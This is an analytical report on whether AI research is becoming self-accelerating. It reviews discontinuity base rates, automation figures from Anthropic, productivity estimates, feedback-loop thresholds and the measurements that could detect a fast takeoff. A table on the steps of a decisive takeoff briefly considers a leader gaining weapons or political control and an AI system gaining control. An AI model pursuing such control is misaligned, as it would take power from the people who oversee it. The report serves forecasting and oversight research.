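The research group AI Impacts collected cases more systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the performance of chess programs. It measures how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance came.

For example, suppose something had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it got there 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress, and large if it was worth at least 100. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value was well outside any plausible continuation of it.

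| | All jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years | Robust jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps, since one event can affect several trends. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, Germany's long-range Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

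Of the trends studied, 32% had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers had deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, and they describe their result as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in those trends. Grace, who reported the findings, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

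*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, addresses the selection problem by starting from 50 technologies on a general Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had shown a big jump. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would reduce the share to 8%. This sample is less biased, but he relied mainly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

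Several of the sudden jumps in technology that AI Impacts identified decided very little. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and its owners sold it. The Paris Gun could fire 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but its payload was small and it could hit only city-sized targets. The first transatlantic cable stopped working after about a month. Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles changed world politics much more, but neither gave the first country to build them permanent control. A sudden jump on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

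A jump can be a sign of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discovery, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. There are also clear exceptions. Five successive Egyptian pyramids raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

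Some jumps come from gradual progress that crosses a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly far enough to cross it. The record then rose about fourfold at once. Someone who tracked both range and speed could have predicted this. AI might produce a similar jump if systems improved steadily at several research tasks but could not run a whole project until they had mastered the last one.

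AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in the two AI trends it studied, which were chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image-recognition error rates from 2010 to 2012. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth, and neither involved AI systems doing AI research.

The study also can't settle whether a fast takeoff is likely, because progress can accelerate without a jump. If AI made ten years of progress in one year, it would be nine years ahead of its old trend, just below AI Impacts' lowest threshold. A reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* gave a similar example of a secret project that spent 10,000 times as much as existing ones. At the rate computing power was then growing, this would have put AI slightly less than four years ahead of trend. In a field that already moves this quickly, a few years of progress could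 overwhelm rivals and regulators without meeting the study's threshold.

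## What measurements of AI research show so far

Finding out whether AI research has already begun to speed itself up requires measurements of that research, because base rates from other technologies can't show it. These measurements are easy to misread, and most come from the companies doing the research. AI can write nearly all of a laboratory's code while the researchers get results only slightly sooner. Even if they get results much sooner, AI may not progress any faster, because the remaining improvements may have become harder to find.

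### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so in September 2026 the company added a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task without people.

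Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution with nobody involved. In August 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

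Reports give different starting points for Claude's share of work at Anthropic. Mint puts it at less than 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as "effectively nothing at the start of the year". These accounts are compatible, and the rise was very steep according to all of them.

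Some of that steepness may come from where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when people stop directing it closely and only supervise. If AI was already doing large parts of most tasks, a modest gain in reliability could have moved a quarter of the work to AL4 in a few months.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task got done, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. People outside the company can't tell which way using Claude as the rater biases the result, but they could check by rating a sample of the same tasks. Epoch AI has done a looser version of this in *Toward an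 O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty research tasks that its staff rated from 0 to 5 on how far they think current AI automates them.

### How much faster researchers get results

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October 2026 study of the company's own workforce, which found that agents' total working hours passed those of employees in March. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six times as many hours as the people directing them.

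*Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of the study, points out that those hours measure time spent computing and using tools, whether or not it produced anything useful. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

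Claude's 80% share of code is weak evidence of how much faster work at Anthropic has become. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code. The article calls this a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time.

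Direct estimates of the gain vary a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several:

- Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reported that it made them about four times as productive.
- Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
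- A 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down.

The last result is the only one that doesn't depend on counting lines of code or asking people how productive they feel, but it is the oldest and doesn't cover the 2026 models. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

People also disagree about what a fourfold gain would do to AI progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold, to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses strong scepticism about this estimate. It offers a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and puts the corresponding figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. On either of the two lower figures, a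 true fourfold gain would already have sped up AI progress substantially, which is a reason either to worry or to distrust the survey.

Agents working by themselves do best at research where a computer can check the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem. But they often fail at complicated debugging, and GPT-6 can't complete some of the debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers finish in hours or days.

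AI agents do worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops set a lower bar than main conferences. There is some evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in research decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

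### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues turned the condition for a self-sustaining loop into something a company could measure. They show that progress would keep speeding up, with no growth in human labour or computing power, if the product of three numbers is above 1:

(growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort) × (growth in research effort for each gain in capability) × (gain in capability for a given growth in algorithmic efficiency)

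They set the first number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. This number corresponds to r and is as uncertain as the other estimates of r. For the third number, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A regression of that score on training compute gives 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute.

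The second number then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Over a year, algorithmic efficiency triples, which adds about 7 points to the index. At the threshold of a 15% gain per point, those points would multiply research effort by about 2.7. That is close to the tripling that laboratories have had to supply each year by hiring people and buying chips, so the threshold is roughly the point at which better AI could supply that growth instead.

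AI did not yet meet this test's threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. If engineers have since become four times as productive, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain overall. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

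### What would change the answer

A different figure for algorithmic progress could reverse this conclusion. The assumed tripling comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in pre-training alone. A 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which covers the whole process of building a model, is tenfold a year. Growth in research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. The table shows how the threshold changes, using fivefold growth in effort as an illustration.

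| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 11% |

The observed 9% would be above the threshold in the second row and below it in the others. But if AI had only doubled researchers' productivity, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, each point would have been worth 4%, below the threshold in every row.

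The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and most of the gain probably came late. If the last eight points had produced the entire fourfold increase, each would have accounted for a 19% increase, enough to meet the original threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues note that research speeds up less than the researchers do, because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

They also describe how a real acceleration could be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Even if it needed no compute, the total would still be 50, so training can't become more than twice as efficient until AI can improve the other process too. They expect such "growth spurts", with the largest gains where results are easy to check.

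Another worry is that some algorithmic gains appear only with more compute, so the 6.5 may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. This also applies to the estimates of r. The paper's appendix suggests that incentives may partly explain the pattern, since laboratories that expect to have more chips next year look for algorithms that work well with more chips. Laboratories stuck with the same chips might look for and find algorithms that don't need more compute.

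In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, describe its calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the calculation is more useful as a list of what to measure than as evidence that the loop is weak. The most valuable missing measurement is probably how much more research a team gets done with one model than with its predecessor. Only the AI companies could run a trial to measure this.

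### Whether AI itself is improving faster

METR's time horizon used to be the clearest public measure of the pace of AI progress. It rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, according to METR's January 2026 figures. For Mythos Preview, which came eight months after GPT-5, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tests contain too few tasks long enough for the best models to fail. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable.

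Because the tests give only a lower bound on the time horizon, they can't show whether its growth accelerated. If the true value was 16 hours, the horizon had been doubling about every 3.7 months since GPT-5, which would continue an already fast trend. If it was 64 hours, the horizon had been doubling in less than two months, which would be a dramatic break from that trend. The tests reached this limit just as automation at Anthropic began to rise steeply.

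The Epoch Capabilities Index can still measure improvements in the best models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The index's new rate was about 15 points a year, so the old one must have been about 8.

Automation can hardly have caused that change. AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, and the company didn't release its coding agent, Claude Code, until the following month. Epoch AI points instead to reasoning models and the laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning. The timing fits only loosely, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. Higher spending alone is a less complete explanation, because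 training compute had already been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and steady growth doesn't explain a change of pace. Moving some of the money into reinforcement learning could explain it.

The speed-up may also have been narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and labs have trained models hardest. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

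The index has risen steadily since 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had risen by 14 points a year over the previous two years. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. That is fast, but only slightly faster than the pace that reasoning models introduced.

Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a break in the trend. In Anthropic's own version of the index, the size of the jump depends on where the new trend starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that if it starts with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's models went from gaining 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it starts with Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the rate went from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. Because moving the starting point by one model more than doubles the speedup, the result depends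 mostly on a single release.

The jump in Mythos Preview's score could have ordinary explanations. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new, larger class, so the jump may have been a one-off gain from extra compute. Todd raises the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* but judged it too early to tell. Anthropic may also tune its models more to the tests it uses internally. The technology writer Ramez Naam rescaled the score to match public ones and got a smaller jump, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports what looks like a mistake in his graph.

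Naam made a broader case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026. He looked at OpenAI's results on real tasks from its own research and read them as flat. If AI were about to take over AI research, one would expect the most progress on those tasks. His reading is consistent with the steady index, and both are evidence against the claim that the explosion was well under way by then.

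These measurements are weaker evidence against the claim that a fast takeoff was about to begin. Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's research in March 2026. Models take months to train, and the research behind them comes earlier, so the models the public could test in September came largely from research led by people. This defence of the claim won't hold for long, because models developed after August 2026 should improve visibly faster if automation matters as much as its proponents expect.

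### A doubling inside Anthropic

The first evidence of that kind came from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to training information, compute figures, staff interviews and results for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

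METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the faster pace of progress. It attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI in research, but considered that share highly uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

That is a large effect, and it is hard to reconcile with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published weeks earlier in September, which found no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since METR's range includes speed-ups well below twofold and a sustained doubling is harder to achieve than a brief one. The steady rise of Epoch AI's index is a separate discrepancy. Both could be right if Anthropic sped up while the best score across all companies did not, or if Anthropic's tests overstate its models' abilities.

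METR also gave reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Outsiders also have to take more on trust than usual. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions, saying that the evidence could help competitors. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Still, METR had seen the evidence, and no outside group had previously had comparable access to measure the pace of a leading laboratory.

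The finding bears on the earlier dispute about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In informal Slack polls in October, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If the overall pace of progress had roughly doubled by then, Redwood Research's guess of a fivefold gain or the AI Futures Project's guess of an eightfold gain looks more realistic than Anthropic's 40-fold.

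Even a true doubling could be a one-off gain and doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A 12-fold gain in research productivity would clear the 15% threshold calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* only if it had taken fewer than about 18 index points since February 2025. Opus 4.8 already accounted for 16 of those points, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The 12-fold figure was also the highest answer in a poll about personal speed. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

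## Which evidence would confirm or refute a fast takeoff

An observation helps decide between two forecasts only if it is more likely under one than the other. Much of the evidence people cite in this debate doesn't help, because it fits both a fast and a slow takeoff.

### Forecasts that people can already check

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* covers predictions from the 2008 to 2013 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about which there is now strong evidence. For each prediction, the author asks whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by the outcome.

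Yudkowsky better predicted how people would build AI. Hanson thought Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered store of facts, was a promising approach, while Yudkowsky called most of it "bogus". Cyc has grown to about 25 million axioms, but the most advanced AI systems do not need it. Hanson also thought software copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI, which now looks wrong. Both men were very unsure about dates, so the review gives Yudkowsky little credit on this point.

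Hanson did better at predicting who would build it. He expected AI designs to converge as the field matured, so that one project could use another's improvements. Most of the field now uses neural networks, largely of a single design, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and engineers can merge some closely related models by averaging their weights. Hanson also expected future systems to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, stood out mainly because its makers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network. The computing power used for training runs then doubled every six months until 2020, a rise of about 65,000-fold.

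The review gives Hanson a narrow win, though a reader who weighs the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear victory. Each man was half right about how AI would be built. Hanson saw that AI would need to know a great deal, but he took seriously the idea that people would type the knowledge in. Yudkowsky saw that this would fail, but he expected insight to produce much of the progress that has come from data and chips.

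These results distinguish between the two positions on whether a small group could overtake the world alone. They are much weaker evidence about speed, and fit a fast takeoff as well as a slow one.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find something to bet on, since they expected similar things until late in the process. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard, solving five of the six problems and missing the hardest.

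The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, because he had given it twice the probability. However, the progress leading up to it looks more like what Christiano described, because a slightly worse AI came first. Google DeepMind's system had finished one point short of gold a year earlier. The bet tested how soon AI would become good at mathematics, and neither man's view of takeoff required a particular answer.

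AI 2027 makes many more predictions, and the AI Futures Project, which published it, has graded them. It found that the quantities in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later put the figure at about 75%. The scenario was published in April 2025 and predicted a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months, until early 2028. At 75%, it would take 31 months, until late 2027.

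That is a good result for a forecast that many readers found absurd, but so far it is mainly evidence about the forecast's dates. The scenario has AI speeding up research only modestly in its first two years, so the forecast could have scored nearly as well in a world heading for a gradual takeoff. The fast and gradual paths diverge after the superhuman coder arrives, when the forecast's research multiplier climbs from 5 to 2,000. The rise from 65% to 75% is slightly more informative. If both figures are averages since publication, progress in the later months must have exceeded 75% of the predicted pace, although a change in the mix of measures could also explain the rise.

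### What AI revenue says about takeoff speed

Christiano tried to draw more evidence from ordinary economic data. He expects AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI will have had less effect by then. To put numbers on how much less, Christiano supposed that such a person would spread their forecast evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between yearly revenues of $10 million and $10 trillion. The low end represents something like ten people in a basement, and the high end is just below his own forecast.

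That range contains six tenfold steps, and on the fast view each has a one-in-six chance of being the step at which takeoff happens. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have passed. That outcome had a probability of two-thirds on the fast view and was nearly certain on the slow view, so it favours the slow view by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, four steps have passed and the factor is 3.

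Revenue is now around that level. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Together that is about $135 billion, before counting any other company.

| Yearly revenue without a takeoff | Share of the fast forecast used up | Factor favouring the slow view | Chance of a fast takeoff, starting from 50% |
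|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 | 40% |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 | 25% |
| $135 billion | 69% | 3.2 | 24% |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 | 14% |

Annualised revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so for companies growing this quickly it is much higher than their actual revenue over the past twelve months. The difference hardly matters on a logarithmic scale. If the true figure were $50 billion, the factor would still be 2.6. For anyone who had already changed their mind at $1 billion, only the change since then is new evidence, which is a factor of about 2.1.

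A more serious objection is that believers in a fast takeoff never accepted the spread. One of them told Christiano that conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and that it would be silly to assign it a prediction and then mark it down. Likewise, believing that some future kind of AI will take off quickly implies nothing about what today's language models will earn. The same critic added that everyone had long known ordinary software could do at least $1 billion of work. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so passing $1 billion should have surprised nobody.

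Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed must have some implications for revenue. If earlier systems transform the world first, the takeoff was slow, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect the impact of earlier systems to level off somewhere. He asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. He is right that the fast view has to exclude some outcomes, but the critic is right that the size of the update depends on the spread of the forecast, which Christiano chose. If a believer in fast takeoff had put the whole forecast between $100 billion and $10 trillion, revenue of $135 billion would favour the slow view by a factor of only 1.07.

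The calculation is therefore useful evidence against the view that AI would remain a curiosity until the last moment. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that the world economy will grow normally until the end, because $135 billion is only about 0.1% of world output. It is almost no evidence against a software explosion inside a rich laboratory, because the laboratory would need large revenues to pay for the chips. The Olympiad result, taken at face value, would also cancel much of the update.

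### Telling a feedback loop from other fast progress

Better evidence would come from the improvement loop itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sets out what an observer would have to measure. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. For AI the number is

R = χ × a / σ

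where:

- a is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is how strongly the same gain lowers research productivity by using up the easier ideas.

Suppose a small gain would make later research 6% more productive, half of that benefit is realized, and the gain makes further progress 2% harder. R is then 0.5 × 6 / 2, or 1.5. The effects of small gains build up from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and die away when it is below 1.

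The formula for R doesn't include the speed of research. In Burtsev's simplest model, a laboratory that doubles its chips and staff gets through ideas twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so R doesn't change. Rapid progress alone therefore doesn't show that the loop is driving progress.

Slow progress doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. A laboratory can't use an improvement to make further ones until the next system is ready, however much money it spends. If R is 1.1 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain grows by at most 10% per cycle and takes at least 3.6 years to double. The laboratory would already have crossed the threshold of R = 1, but observers couldn't tell from its benchmark scores.

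Burtsev's simulations include both kinds of misleading case. In one, R never reaches 1, yet feedback brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence by 22 years. In another, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human level, so the self-amplifying phase ends before most people would start looking for it. With much stronger feedback, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less than half a year. These results are illustrations, since Burtsev took the starting time scale from surveys of experts and chose the strength of feedback himself because nobody has estimated it from data.

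Measuring R inside a single laboratory could also miss a loop that runs between laboratories. If two laboratories each had an R of 0.7 from their own work and gained another 0.4 from each other's discoveries, neither would sustain the acceleration alone, but together they would have an R of 1.1. Such an acceleration would support the claim that the loop speeds itself up, but count against the claim that one laboratory pulls far ahead of the rest, because it would depend on ideas spreading.

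Burtsev's condition closely resembles the one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where the combined strength of the feedback loops has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithms could keep improving at an accelerating rate while the abilities of the resulting systems did not, for example if those abilities were approaching a ceiling. An observer would therefore need to track both algorithmic progress and the systems' abilities.

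### Tests for each of the five steps

The case for a decisive early phase has five steps. The table lists some observations that would support each step and some that would count against it.

| Step | Observation | What it supports | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI takes over AI research | AI matches human teams on whole projects in randomised trials, and people's share of the work keeps falling | Step 1 | Strongly, but it leaves step 2 open |
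| 1 | A few per cent of tasks still need people year after year, though AI handles ever longer ones | A plateau short of full automation | Moderately, since a later model might master them |
| 2. The loop speeds itself up | Experiments on fixed chips put r clearly above 1 for several generations of models | Step 2 | Strongly for the next few doublings, weakly after that |
| 2 | The same experiments put r clearly below 1 | Gains that fade | Strongly, unless a new approach opens up easier ideas |
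| 2 | Benchmark scores rise faster while spending on chips also rises | Either view | Weakly |
| 3. Nothing stops it early | Progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating through several doublings while generation times fall | Steps 2 and 3 | Very strongly |
| 3 | Generation times level off near today's | A less explosive takeoff | Moderately, since larger gains per round could make up for it |
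| 4. Others can't catch up or respond | The leader's unreleased models move further ahead, measured in months | Step 4 | Moderately, since a leak could close the gap |
| 4 | Rivals reproduce each internal advance within weeks | A takeoff without a single winning company | Strongly, though an AI system could still gain control |
| 5. The outcome is settled | The leader turns better software into weapons, factories or political control before rivals match it | Step 5 | Very strongly, but too late to be useful |

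An experiment could measure r more cleanly than historical data allow, because laboratories have always added researchers and chips together. A company could give several groups of AI researchers the same chips and the same problem, such as reducing the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, and vary the size of the groups. If 10,000 AI researchers made progress ten times as fast as 100 did, λ would be 0.5. The company could repeat the experiment after software quality had doubled. If a group of the same size then progressed 30% more slowly, β would be about 0.51 and r about 0.97. If it progressed 25% more slowly, β would be about 0.42 and r about 1.2.

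A difference of five percentage points in the second measurement would therefore reverse the forecast's direction. A single trial would be unlikely to settle that direction, although it is much easier to assign copies of an AI system to groups of different sizes than to assign human researchers.

Holding computing power fixed also matters for step 3. A laboratory could reserve a block of chips and record every few months how capable a model it can train on them. If the results improved faster and faster, extra training hardware could not be the explanation. The results would still depend on experiments run elsewhere in the company, so the cleanest test would also limit the chips available for research.

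Generation times are easier to collect, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report them, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check. He warns against using doubling times instead. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first multiplies ability by 2, the second by 4 and the third by 16. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75, but the generations are no shorter. An observer who tracked only doubling times would miss the limit that the three-month generation time places on the process.

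*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that companies could start tracking to show how much research is left to people. Researcher headcount, the division of computing power between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital are relatively easy to track. Records of how researchers spend their time take more effort. Randomised comparisons of people and AI take much more, but they avoid a weakness of benchmarks, which concentrate on software engineering and don't show how much AI helps in a real workplace.

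Each measure can mislead on its own, so they recommend combining the measures. A company that spends $3 billion on researchers and $7 billion on chips has a capital share of 70%. If chips doubled in price and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 82% without any extra automation. Checking headcount and researchers' time would expose the mistake of reading that rise as automation.

Outsiders can already estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, but most of the other tests require access to the companies. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. To estimate r, a regulator would need to know how a company divides its research budget among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. To notice the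 start of an explosion, it would need to know what fraction of research contributions come from AI and how fast algorithms are improving.

Gaps between developers are even harder to measure. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that an outside group can examine one company's unreleased models, but comparing companies would require running the same tests inside several of them.

### How early anyone could tell

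Even perfect measurements would leave room for doubt, because they cover only past progress. Ord shows that no finite stretch of returns can establish whether growth will reach infinity, unless we assume a formula for what comes next. Returns could later rise or fall enough to change the outcome. He still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether returns are rising or falling, and at how far generation times could shrink.

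His result is less damaging than it may sound, since a fast takeoff doesn't need infinite growth. But an observer who waited for all the doublings in the 17-month example would confirm the takeoff only after it had happened. Anyone who wants a warning has to extrapolate from the first two or three.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before making a mistake. A system that fails one task in 100 averages 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails one in 1,000 averages 1,000. As reliability approaches 100%, this average approaches infinity, even though the system has only become perfect at one kind of task. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so an explosive rise in it could mean that AI had mastered the kinds of task in the test while other abilities lagged.

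In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how soon an observer could detect an explosion under favourable conditions. They used the same equation and values as the 17-month example but let progress arrive as separate ideas at random times. Each idea improves software by a fixed percentage, which makes the next idea likely to come sooner. The observer watches the gaps between ideas and must decide whether the ideas are arriving at a steady rate or speeding up, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

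The answer depends heavily on the size of the ideas. The last column gives the time left before the model reaches infinity.

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed to decide | Expected months before the decision | Expected months left, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4 to 6.9) |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.8) |
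| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) |

An observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but only after progress has become about ten times faster if it comes in doublings. An engineer who sees every small improvement would therefore recognise it much earlier than an outsider who sees only finished models.

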